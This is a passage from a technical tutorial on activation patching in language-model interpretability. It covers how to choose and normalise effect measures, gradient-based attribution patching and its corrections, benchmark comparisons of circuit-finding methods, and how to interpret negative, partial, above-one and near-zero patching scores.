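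With noising, the problem is instead that a probability can't exceed 1. Corrupting a harmful head in the clean run should raise the probability of "Mary", but if that probability is already 0.98, it can rise by at most 0.02.

### When damage looks like recovery

Logit difference has a weakness of its own. Suppose it is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and a patch simply wrecks the model, so that every token becomes equally likely. The logit difference is then 0, and the normalised effect is

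$$\frac{0 - (-4)}{4 - (-4)} = 0.5$$

The patch appears to restore half the behaviour, although the model can no longer do anything. The score rises because the corrupted model strongly favoured "John", and the damage removed that preference.

We can see the problem in the log probabilities of the two answers. The table compares the wrecked model with one that really is halfway between the two answers. For simplicity, we assume that "Mary" and "John" share all the probability in every run except the wrecked one. The last three columns are normalised effects.

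| Run | log P(Mary) | log P(John) | Logit difference | log P(Mary) | KL from clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −0.02 | −4.02 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | −4.02 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halfway restored | −0.69 | −0.69 | 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Wrecked | −10.82 | −10.82 | 0.5 | −1.70 | −1.78 |

In the halfway run, "Mary" has risen and "John" has fallen. In the wrecked run, both have fallen far below their lowest values in the unpatched runs. A plot with one line for each answer makes the two runs easy to tell apart. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports the normalised log probabilities of the clean and corrupted answers separately, alongside the logit difference.

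The risk of a false positive depends on the corrupted prompt. When all three names are unrelated to the originals, the prompt gives little basis for preferring "John" to "Mary", so the corrupted logit difference should be near 0 and general damage to the model should not raise it. The risk is greatest with the role swap, because the model then favours the wrong answer about as strongly as it favours the right one on the clean prompt, and general damage can raise the logit difference towards 0.

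### Comparing whole distributions

KL divergence is useful when the behaviour can't be reduced to a choice between two tokens. It also registers harmful components, and in Zhang and Nanda's role-swap sweep it detected both negative name movers. However, it counts every change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task, such as a shift in how likely the model is to produce a name at all.

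The score depends on the reference distribution. The wrecked model scores −1.78 in the table above, which uses divergence from the clean run. If the researcher instead measures how far the patch moves the output from the corrupted run, the same model scores 2.78, higher than a complete restoration.

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) points out that a divergence from the corrupted output alone can give high importance to a connection that moves the output away from both runs. The paper tests a directional version,

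$$m = D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{corr}} \,\Vert\, P) - D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\Vert\, P)$$

which is high only if the output is closer to the clean run than to the corrupted one. It performed much like logit difference, and the paper kept logit difference as its main measure. The agreement is reassuring for that task, but it doesn't remove the problem of damage. In the example above, the wrecked model is equally far from both runs, so its directional divergence is 0 and its normalised effect is again 0.5.

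Calculating another measure takes almost no extra compute once the patched run is finished. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend recording several measures for every patch and comparing the plots. They trust logit difference most when the measures disagree.

### Dividing by a small gap

Researchers can set a minimum gap between the clean and corrupted runs before the experiment and exclude prompt pairs that fall below it, because their normalised effects would be unstable.

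Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, used such a rule in a preregistered protocol. Xun trained a small model on simulated systems in which X and Y are negatively correlated even though raising X raises Y. The measure was the slope of the model's predictions for Y as X increased. With observational records in the prompt, the slope was often negative. With zeros in place of those records, the model usually got the direction right. Xun copied activations from the run with zeros into the run with the real records and calculated

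$$R = \frac{s_{\text{patched}} - s_{\text{records}}}{s_{\text{zeros}} - s_{\text{records}}}$$

leaving out every system in which the denominator was 0.05 or less. Elsewhere in the study, Xun treats a slope no steeper than 0.05 as flat, so the rule drops cases in which the two runs barely differ. It also drops negative gaps, which would reverse the sign of the ratio. Patching the positions of the records in the early layers gave an $R$ of about 1. Even with the exclusions, though, three randomly chosen heads reached about 0.4 in absolute value, so a moderate ratio was weak evidence.

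By contrast, *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how vision-language models read bar charts, confirms that no sample had a gap below 0.000001. This rules out division by zero but still allows small gaps.

The order of averaging matters too. Let $E_i$ be the raw effect for prompt pair $i$ and $G_i$ its gap. A researcher can average the ratios or divide the averages:

$$\text{mean of ratios} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{E_i}{G_i}, \qquad \text{ratio of means} = \frac{\sum_i E_i}{\sum_i G_i}$$

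Suppose three pairs have gaps of 8, 7 and 0.2, and a patch shifts the measure by 2, 1.75 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. Their mean is 0.67, but the ratio of means is 0.27. The mean of ratios gives every pair the same weight, so one unstable pair can dominate it. The ratio of means weights each pair by its gap, so the unstable pair has little effect, but the result depends mostly on the pairs with the largest gaps. A large difference between the two numbers is a reason to inspect the individual pairs.

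*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) averages ratios for a task in which the model finds the largest number in a prompt. The gaps it divides by average 10 to 13 logits, so small denominators are probably not a serious problem. However, one of the two tokens it compares isn't an answer to the clean prompt, so a score of 1 doesn't mean a full effect. The paper also reports how often the patch makes the expected token the model's top choice. In some cases that rate is near zero, and the normalised score then measures only how far the logits moved.

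The denominator can also be the effect of another patch, rather than the gap between clean and corrupted runs. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) replaced the final token's activation at one layer and compared the gain with that from replacing it at that layer and every later one. Replacing it at one layer produced less than 2% of the gain from replacing it at all of them. Readers could easily mistake this figure for a share of the clean behaviour.

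One can also skip the division and report the raw change. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copies an activation from a prompt that states a constraint explicitly and measures the change in the log-probability gap between the right answer and a tempting shortcut. A patch succeeds if it moves the gap by more than 1 nat where the constraint applies and by no more than 1 nat where it doesn't. The researchers set that threshold in advance, against a typical spread of about 3 nats. A change of 1 nat multiplies the odds of one answer against the other by about 2.7, whatever the original gap. Raw changes are harder to compare between models, since one model's logits may vary much more than another's.

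### Several right or wrong answers

"The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" has 54 acceptable two-digit endings. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores such prompts by adding up probabilities:

$$\text{PD} = \sum_{y > 45} p_y - \sum_{y \le 45} p_y$$

The paper argues that probability differences are easier to compare across prompts. A logit difference of 3 means the same odds whether the two answers together have 90% of the probability or 0.1%, while a probability difference is small if the model gives most of the probability to other answers. But summing probabilities over a set of answers doesn't remove the distortions of measuring in probability. The logarithm of the ratio of the two sums, one for correct answers and one for incorrect answers, would still include the whole set and would have no floor at zero.

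When the model chooses from a short list of options, another approach is to compare one option's logit with an average. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) takes the logit of the model's original confidence level minus the mean logit of the other nine. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) compares the change in the correct option's logit with the mean change across all four options, and separately checks whether the correct option ranks first. These measures can detect components that work by lowering the logits of wrong answers. However, lowering an option that had no chance changes the score as much as lowering a plausible one, even though it hardly affects the model's output.

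Some behaviours need one measure to show that they occur and another to locate them in the model. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards itself. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) measures it as the shift in the expected value of the model's answer over a set of numerical options. To find the components involved, the paper uses the logit of the correct option minus the logit of the option that matches the anchor. This simpler measure can miss a component that moves the estimate towards the anchor without favouring the option that matches it.

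### Answers longer than one token

A next-token logit difference can't separate answers that share their first token, as "San Francisco" and "San Diego" may. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* scores the complete answer instead. It feeds the answer's tokens to the model one by one, a procedure called teacher forcing, and adds up their log probabilities:

$$S(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(a_t \mid \text{prompt}, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

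The measure is $S$ for the original answer minus $S$ for the counterfactual one. Longer answers tend to have lower totals, but if this shifts the measure by the same amount in every run, the shift cancels in the normalised effect, which uses only differences between runs. A remaining drawback is that the later tokens of an answer may score well even if the model would never have started that answer.

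Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, describes two KL measures for longer outputs. Next-token patching adds up the divergence between the unpatched and patched models at each position, always after the correct preceding tokens. Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of entire sequences. For two tokens, it equals

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(t_1) \,\Vert\, P'(t_1)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{t_1 \sim P}\Big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(t_2 \mid t_1) \,\Vert\, P'(t_2 \mid t_1)\big)\Big]$$

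where $P$ is the unpatched model and $P'$ the patched one. The second term averages over first tokens that the unpatched model would write itself, so it captures how the tokens depend on each other. For long outputs the average is too expensive to calculate exactly.

### Open-ended text

An open-ended prompt has no right answer to score, but sometimes it is enough to measure a single decision within the text. To study when a model starts a citation, *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) compares the logit of an opening square bracket with that of a full stop. It keeps only examples with the same template in which the two runs clearly favour opposite tokens. The result concerns the decision to cite, not whether the citation is correct.

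For texts without such a decision point, Sun proposes what the paper calls clean-to-clean patching:

1. Sample a response from the model and treat it as the reference.
2. Run the model on the prompt with padding in place of the response, and store the activations.
3. Run the model on the text with the response, copy in activations from the padded run, and measure how much less likely the response becomes.

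The components with large effects are those the model needs to reproduce its response. Sun applied this method to step-by-step answers to questions about sport, using gradients to estimate the effects. The method needs no labels or corrupted prompt, but padding removes the response's grammar and style along with its reasoning, so a component can score highly for supporting any of the three. The measure also doesn't reflect whether the response was true.

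The other option is to let the patched model generate text and then judge it, as Akarlar did when sorting continuations into correct and hallucinated. Reading the output shows what replaced the original answer, which a score for that answer can't. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), a fall in the original answer's probability from 0.90 to 0.05 would give a patch effect of $0.90/0.05 - 1 = 17$. The effect would be the same whether another answer had taken over or the model had stopped making sense, so the paper also classifies the text that the model generates after the patch. Like accuracy, judged outputs miss effects too small to change the text's category, and random sampling adds noise.

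A reward model already outputs a single number, so researchers don't have to choose how to reduce its output to one. Nadaf divides the change in reward by the original reward gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

### Measuring something inside the model

The measure can also be an internal quantity, such as a name mover's attention to "Mary", the activation of one neuron or the output of a probe. Researchers can then search for the components that control a particular head, even on prompts where the final answer doesn't change.

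Measuring the effect on a quantity inside the model shows what influences that quantity, which may not be what influences the answer. Okamoto and Sarti (2026), in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, studied how Llama-3.3-70B represents the user's expertise. They added the activation difference between two conversations at one layer and recorded a probe's confidence at the last layer. The normalised effect was 0.01 at layer 8, where expertise was easiest to decode, and 0.86 at layer 36. They conclude that the model stores the information early but acts on it only later.

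Part of this rise would occur with almost any measure, because adding a full activation difference at the readout itself must have an effect of about 1. It is also unclear what the last-layer probe detects, since probes for expertise had fallen to near chance by layer 40. The model's output is better evidence. Patches in late layers changed about a third of the five most likely next tokens, while patches at layer 8 changed almost none.

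*Weight Patching* (2026) checks its internal measure, similarity to an intermediate vector, against KL divergence on the output. When Llama-3.1-8B was instructed to answer in English capital letters, the two measures gave nearly identical maps of the important heads and neurons. The comparison covers only one task and the heat maps were compared by eye, but it is the right kind of check because it tests whether the components that control the internal quantity also control the output.

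## Estimating patching effects with gradients

Exact patching takes a separate run for every site, which quickly gets too slow for neurons and long prompts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient of the measure. It is good for finding candidate sites, but it greatly underestimates some effects, so an important site can rank near the bottom.

### Three passes for every site

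Let $h_d$ be the activation at a site in the donor run and $h_r$ the activation there in the recipient run. Attribution patching estimates how much the patch changes the measure as

$$\hat{E} = (h_d - h_r) \cdot \nabla_h m(x_r)$$

where $x_r$ is the recipient's input. The gradient $\nabla_h m$ is the rate at which the measure changes as each number in the activation changes. The formula multiplies each rate by the distance the patch moves that number and adds up the results. It is exact if the measure changes at a constant rate all the way from $h_r$ to $h_d$.

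Two forward passes, one on each input, supply the activations at every site. One backward pass through the recipient run supplies all the gradients, because backpropagation works from the output towards the input and computes the derivative for every activation on the way. After that, each site costs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum:

```
donor     = forward(model, clean)        # activations at every site
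recipient = forward(model, corrupted)
grad      = backward(score, recipient)   # gradients at every site

for site in sites:
    estimate[site] = sum((donor[site] - recipient[site]) * grad[site])
```

This code estimates denoising effects. For noising, the backward pass goes through the clean run instead. Both forward passes are already available, so estimating noising effects as well takes only one more backward pass.

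The estimates for sites in the same layer add up, so the estimate for an MLP is the sum of the estimates for its neurons. Exact effects add up this way only if the sites don't interact.

The measure must have a useful gradient. This rules out accuracy and rank, because a tiny change in an activation almost never alters them. It also helps to record a neuron's value after its activation function. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that this makes no difference to an exact patch but makes the measure closer to linear in the patched value.

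### How an important site gets a small estimate

Suppose the measure is a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and the patch moves $z$ from −8 to +8. The true effect is

$$\sigma(8) - \sigma(-8) = 0.999$$

but the estimate is

$$16 \times \sigma'(-8) = 16 \times 0.000335 = 0.005$$

The curve is almost flat at −8, so the gradient there doesn't reflect the steep rise around zero. The estimate can also be too large, as when moving $z$ from 0 to 8 has a true effect of 0.5 but an estimated effect of 2. An overestimate does less harm because it puts the site near the top of the ranking, where an exact patch will reveal the error.

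If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is likewise a sigmoid function of how well that key matches the query. A head that gives a position almost no weight in the recipient run but a large weight in the donor run can therefore get an estimate near zero. In Pythia-12B, Kramár and colleagues found that many of the sites the estimates ranked far too low were queries and keys whose patches substantially changed an attention weight.

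Effects of opposite sign cause a different error. Suppose a head raises the measure by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient overstates that decrease by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect.

Estimates also tend to be poor for large parts of the model's state, such as the whole residual stream, where a patch can change the scale that layer norm divides by. In most experiments, there are few enough of these sites to measure their effects exactly by patching each one.

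### Repairs and what they cost

| Method | Cost for one prompt pair |
|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass for all sites |
| AtP\*, query and key correction | Less than 2 further forward passes |
| AtP\*, GradDrop | 1 further backward pass per layer, or about half that if the code reuses intermediate results |
| Edge attribution patching | About the same number of passes as attribution patching |
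| Integrated gradients, moving the inputs | Grows with the number of steps |
| Integrated gradients, moving the activations | Grows with steps × layers |
| Integrated gradients, one site at a time | 1 backward pass per step for each site |
| Second-order correction | 2 backward passes per step for each site |
| Relevance patching | Same as attribution patching |

Kramár and colleagues propose an improved method called AtP\*. Its first part handles saturated attention by calculating the new attention weights exactly for each patched query or key, and using the gradient only for what happens after the softmax. If $\sigma$ in the example above were an attention weight, this would recover the full change of 0.999.

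The second part, GradDrop, deals with cancellation. It repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries one of two opposing effects leaves the other visible. Because the estimates lose their signs, the result doesn't show whether a site helps or harms.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, counting the passes each method needed to find and confirm the sites with the largest effects. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that patched sites in groups, and AtP\* found sites that plain attribution patching had missed. The team recommends the full AtP\* method for a single prompt pair. Cancellations tend to differ between pairs, so for many pairs the team recommends only the query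 and key correction for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons.

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of a connection instead of a whole component. It multiplies the change in the sender's output by the gradient at the receiver's input:

$$\hat{E}_{u \to v} = (h_{u,d} - h_{u,r}) \cdot \nabla_{\text{input of } v}\, m(x_r)$$

This gives finer detail but has the same problem with curved functions.

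Integrated gradients reduce that problem by averaging the gradient at several points between the recipient and donor activations:

$$\hat{E}_{\text{IG}} = (h_d - h_r) \cdot \frac{1}{S} \sum_{k=1}^{S} \nabla_h m\big(x_r \mid h \leftarrow h_r + \tfrac{k - 1/2}{S}(h_d - h_r)\big)$$

In the sigmoid example, five steps give 1.05 and ten give 0.999. Following this formula exactly requires moving one site at a time. Versions that use less compute move many sites together, so the gradient at one site also reflects changes at the others.

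*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a second-order term to the gradient estimate, $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$, where $\delta = h_d - h_r$ and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the measure. Zhang and Wang argue that most of the estimate's error comes from the layers after the patched site. For neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function and almost uncorrelated with it. This finding is compatible with the query and key correction, which corrects for a softmax immediately after the patched site.

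One such correction raises the sigmoid estimate only from 0.005 to 0.048, while splitting the move into five corrected steps gives 0.95. The table shows Zhang and Wang's results for real models. Errors are averaged over the five components with the largest true effects and given as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five corrected steps | Integrated gradients, 10 steps |
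|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Not run |

Integrated gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, but on Pythia-410M the error was still about 18% with 35 steps. Something other than the number of steps probably caused this error, such as a mismatch between how the study computed the estimates and how it computed the exact effects.

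A more basic objection is that correcting a site's estimate takes more computation than patching the site exactly, which takes one forward pass. Zhang and Wang propose correcting only the sites that a reliability score flags, but the score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate, so calculating it requires calculating the correction first.

Relevance patching avoids the extra passes. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle et al., 2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing an output back to its inputs. In practice, the backward pass treats some quantities as constants, such as the scale in layer norm and the attention weights. On 100 IOI prompt pairs, this raised the correlation between estimated and exact effects for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs from 0.006 to 0.956. A few very large effects can dominate a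 correlation, so part of the gain may come from the first MLP, where ordinary gradients give poor estimates.

The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. Holding attention weights constant also removes any effect that comes from changing where a later head attends, which is how S-inhibition heads work. Relevance patching takes more setup than ordinary gradients because its rules must suit the model's architecture.

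### How the methods rank on a benchmark

In the circuit-localisation track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks were IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions. They did not test every model on every task, since GPT-2 small, for example, can do only IOI.

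Each method scores the model's connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring ones, in ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the model, and patches everything else with activations from a counterfactual prompt. For a circuit $C$ and a full model $N$, faithfulness is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ is the logit difference and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything patched. The main score below is the area between the curve of $f$ across circuit sizes and the line $f = 1$, so lower is better. The first column of scores is a plain average over the eleven combinations of model and task. The last column comes from a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, where 1 is a perfect ranking of its connections and 0.5 is chance.

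| Method | Average | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen | Hard science, Llama | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients on inputs | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Edge attribution | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Edge attribution, integrated gradients on activations | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Node attribution, integrated gradients | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
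| Node attribution | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes (similarity of vectors, no patching) | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Trained mask over connections | | 0.03 | 0.03 | | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | | 0.02 | 0.49 | | 0.28 |
| Random | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |

Mueller and colleagues rank edge attribution with integrated gradients on the inputs first overall. It has a small lead over plain edge attribution, which does better on the hard science questions. The gap between edge and node methods is much larger, partly because the scoring counts each node as all of its outgoing edges.

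Exact edge patching measures the effects that gradient methods only estimate. It did best on GPT-2 small but badly on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues had to run it on fewer examples because it is slow. They also point out that the effects of patching connections separately may not predict what happens when many change together. The benchmark therefore measures how well methods find circuits, not how accurately they estimate individual effects. Zhang and Wang (2026) measure that accuracy directly, and also report that their correction improves the benchmark's faithfulness scores.

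### Rank, re-measure and sample

Researchers should use gradients to choose which sites to patch, but the effects they report should come from exact patches. Kramár and colleagues rank sites by the absolute value of the estimated effect, then patch the top sites exactly, in order, which removes the false positives.

The cutoff for choosing which heads to re-measure should be generous. In Zhang and Wang's IOI experiment on GPT-2 small, head 4.11 had the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching underestimated it by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who re-measured only the top 26 heads would have missed it.

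A researcher can estimate how many important sites the ranking missed by exactly patching a random sample of the remaining sites. Suppose the researcher ranks the 36,864 neurons of GPT-2 small at one token position, patches the top 500 exactly, and then patches 300 chosen at random from the rest. If three of the 300 have effects above the threshold of interest, the estimated miss rate is 1%, or about 360 neurons. If none do, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is still about $3/300$, so up to about 360 neurons above the threshold could remain. Sampling more heavily just below the cutoff makes sense, provided the calculation weights each group by its size.

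Kramár and colleagues test many low-ranked sites per run by patching random subsets of them. For each site, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with the average effect of those that don't. This gives an upper confidence limit on the largest effect that the ranking missed. The method assumes that effects roughly add up, so strong interactions between sites can make the limit misleading.

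Exact patches on a random sample of sites can also help correct the estimates for sites that are not patched. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* that on a single prompt, many estimates are wrong in the same direction. Their method uses some of its exact patches on a random sample spread across large and small estimates, and the rest on the leading sites. It then adds the sample's median error to every unmeasured estimate. With 256 exact patches per layer in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to patch only the leading sites.

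The leading sites did not work well in place of the random sample. Correcting the other sites' estimates by the leading sites' median error made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings, and nearly doubled the average error on IOI in Gemma-2-9B. The correction made little difference to finding the ten largest effects, because re-measuring the leading sites already found nearly all of them.

Zhang and colleagues also learned corrections on one set of prompts and applied them to average effects on another. The corrections reduced the error by 75% to 79% in two models for factual recall, but increased it by 52% for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. When learning the corrections, they had measured each site mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts were probably not typical.

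## Reading the size and sign of an effect

A normalised effect measures a component's share of the task only if the components' contributions add together and none of them opposes the others. In that case, a head scoring 0.3 does 30% of the task. In practice, scores are often negative or above 1, and a component the model relies on can score close to 0.

### How scores leave the range from 0 to 1

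Suppose the logit difference is −3 in the corrupted run and 3 in the clean run, a gap of 6. Two components account for all of it. Component A contributes 8 more in the clean run than in the corrupted run, and component B contributes 2 less. If the contributions simply add, denoising gives these results:

| Restored | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −3 | 0 |
| A | 5 | 1.33 |
| B | −5 | −0.33 |
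| A and B | 3 | 1 |

Restoring A overshoots because B is still corrupted and opposes the right answer less than in the clean run. In this additive model, the scores of all the components sum to 1, so if one is negative, the others must total more than 1. Noising A and B separately gives the same two scores.

### Scores near 1 and partial scores

A denoising score near 1 means that the patch was enough to bring the measure back to its clean value. Several situations can produce it:

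- All the information about the difference may pass through this site. Noising it should then also score near 1.
- The site may be one of several that are each enough alone. Noising it alone then has little effect, while noising all of them together has a large one.
- The site may come late and hold an answer that earlier components worked out, like the "Prize" neuron. Patching the places it reads from, on pairs that change one property at a time, helps to find where the work happens.
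- The site may contain large contributions of opposite sign that happen to sum to about 1. Patching its parts separately brings them out.

An average score of 0.4 could mean that the patch moves every prompt pair 40% of the way, or that it moves 40% of the pairs all the way and leaves the rest unchanged. A histogram of the individual pairs' scores distinguishes these cases. If every pair moves partway, the component probably works alongside others, and patching it together with the next strongest candidates should raise the score. In a noising experiment, a partial score can also mean that other components made up for some of the loss.

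A partial shift often leaves the model's answer unchanged. Such shifts are still useful in exploratory work, but *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a higher standard for claiming that a patch transfers a computation. It copies head activations between prompts that share a template and a set of items but ask for different computations. The patch must change which answer ranks higher, and do so more than a patch from a prompt that asks for the same computation. A shift in log probability without a change in ranking shows only that the patch affects the model. This standard suits claims about a whole set of heads, because a head that is one of five equal contributors would fail it when patched alone.

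### Negative scores

A negative denoising score means that restoring a clean activation moved the output further from the clean answer. Ranking scores by absolute size hides this difference in direction. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) patched the heads of a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. One head recovered 13.2% of the gap, but the largest deviations of two other heads were −25.5% and −18.5%.

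If denoising a component makes the corrupted run worse, the component may work against the correct answer, or its clean activation may be incompatible with the corrupted activations around it. Noising the component in the clean run distinguishes these explanations. It should improve the run in the first case, and harm it or have no effect in the second.

The sign of the gap also matters when effects are unnormalised. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often uses a word that the prompt has forbidden, such as answering "Paris" after "Do not use the word 'Paris'". Rana copied the residual stream at the answer position from a run without the prohibition into a run with the prohibition, for 125 prompts where the model had obeyed and 125 where it had not. The patch raised the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.38 when the model had obeyed, but lowered it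 by up to 0.15 when the model had disobeyed.

The 0.38 comes from the last layer, where the patched run must reproduce the donor's output exactly. The effect there is the difference between the two unpatched runs, so its sign shows whether the prohibition had made the word less or more likely. If we divided each prompt's effect by that difference, both groups would score exactly 1 at that layer. Part of the contrast between the groups comes from how Rana formed them, since a prompt counted as a failure only if the forbidden word appeared. Averaging over all 250 prompts would have given about 0.13 at the last layer and hidden the reversal.

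### Negative heads

GPT-2 small's negative name movers oppose the answer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that noising head 10.7 raised the logit difference by 1.25, and noising head 11.10 raised it by 0.83. The size and sign of these effects can depend on which other heads are noised. With S-inhibition head 8.6 already noised, the two increases halved, to 0.62 and 0.41. With the name movers noised, noising head 10.7 lowered the logit difference by 0.27.

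A 2023 study of one attention head in GPT-2 small offers a possible explanation. As *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) summarizes it, the head suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Such a head suppresses the right answer only when the model is about to give it. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) found components that promote the answer in one task and suppress it in another. "Negative" therefore describes a head's effect on one behaviour under particular conditions.

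Leaving negative heads out of a circuit can make it look complete when it isn't. Suppose four heads each add 2 to the logit difference, a fifth subtracts 2, and the logit difference would be 0 without them. The full model then has a logit difference of 6. A circuit with only three of the positive heads also has a logit difference of 6, so it appears to recover 100% of the behaviour even though it is missing a positive head and the negative head.

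Patching the heads outside the circuit one at a time would reveal the error in this example, because one would score 0.33 and another −0.33. Removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model would not reveal it, because the omitted +2 and −2 cancel each other no matter which other heads the researcher removes. Heimersheim and Nanda describe accounting for negative components when judging a circuit as an unsolved problem. KL divergence from the full model's output is a partial remedy, since it can detect omitted heads whose effects cancel only on average or that also affect other tokens.

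### Scores above 1

A score above 1 means the patched run overshot the run it was moving towards. A very small gap between the two original runs can cause this, so it makes sense to check the denominator first. If the gap is large, the simplest explanation is that the patch left an opposing component unpatched, as in the example with A and B. A sweep should then find components with negative scores, and patching them as well should bring the total back towards 1. If the sweep finds none, the contributions probably don't add, and later layers respond more strongly to the patched activation in its new surroundings than they would in its own run.

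### Contrast and level

A patch measures how much a component's contribution differs between two inputs, whereas ablation measures how much the component contributes on one of them. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which each component adds its own term to a margin, and the sign of the margin decides the answer. If $c(x)$ is a component's contribution on input $x$, then

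$$\text{patching changes the margin by } c(x_{\text{donor}}) - c(x_{\text{recipient}}), \qquad \text{removal changes it by } -c(x_{\text{recipient}})$$

Khemais calls the quantity that patching measures the contrast and the one that removal measures the level. Neither limits the size of the other.

Suppose the donor's margin is +4 and the recipient's is −2. Both margins come entirely from two components, which each contribute +2 on the donor input and −1 on the recipient input. The table shows what happens to the recipient when one component takes a new value and the other stays at −1.

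| Value of one component | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (unchanged) | −2 | Recipient's |
| 0 (removed) | −1 | Recipient's |
| 0.5 (average of the two inputs) | −0.5 | Recipient's |
| 2 (patched from the donor) | +1 | Donor's |

Patching either component flips the answer, but ablating either one does not. Someone who used only one method would call both components decisive if they patched, or dispensable if they ablated.

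In the table, zero ablation is also a weak version of the patch, since moving from −1 to 0 covers a third of the distance from −1 to 2. Ahmad and colleagues treat every ablation as a dose of the change from one input to the other. They point out that replacing activations with zeros or dataset averages gives a dose that varies with the prompt's activations.

Patching a component can also have no effect even when removing it would change the answer. Suppose a component contributes −3 to the margin on both inputs. Patching it from one input to the other changes nothing, but removing it would raise a margin of −2 to +1 and flip the answer.

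In a small transformer trained on a synthetic lookup task, Khemais patched the output of the first layer's MLP and got a median score of 1.043 on 20 pairs, with the answer flipping in 85% of cases. Removing the relevant directions from the same MLP's weights left 57% of the answers correct. The two methods disagree, but less sharply than in the theory, because getting 43% of the answers wrong is a substantial effect.

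In the additive model, a component can score above 1 only if something else has a contrast of the opposite sign. Each redundant component in the worked example scores only 3/6, or 0.5, and with more equal components each would score even less. The model therefore does not support Khemais's reading of scores above 1 as a sign of redundancy.

### Scores near 0

*HydraHead* (2026) describes a common way of reading noising results, in which a negligible change marks a component as dispensable. But the result shows only that the rest of the model can manage without that one component on these prompts, and the model may not be able to lose several such components at once. A near-zero score has many possible explanations:

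| Possible explanation | Next experiment |
|---|---|
| The component does the same thing on both inputs | Compare its activations in the two runs, or replace it with an average over ordinary text |
| Another component can do its job | Noise it again with the suspected substitutes already noised |
| It needs a partner that is still corrupted | Patch in the other direction, or restore both |
| Later layers get the same information from other positions | Patch all those positions together, or patch a later layer |
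| Opposing contributions cancel inside the site | Patch the parts separately |
| Effects cancel across prompts | Look at individual pairs |
| The measure is at its limit | Score the same runs with another measure |
| The code patched the wrong place | Patch a site whose effect is known in advance |
| The component plays no part in the behaviour | Rule out the other explanations |

Patching one position can have little effect because the same information is available at other positions. In Rana's experiment, patching the answer position in layers 0 to 17 changed the forbidden word's probability by less than 0.01. The prohibition strongly affected the model's output, but in those layers it was still available at the positions of the instruction, where later layers could read it.

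### Information that is present but has no effect

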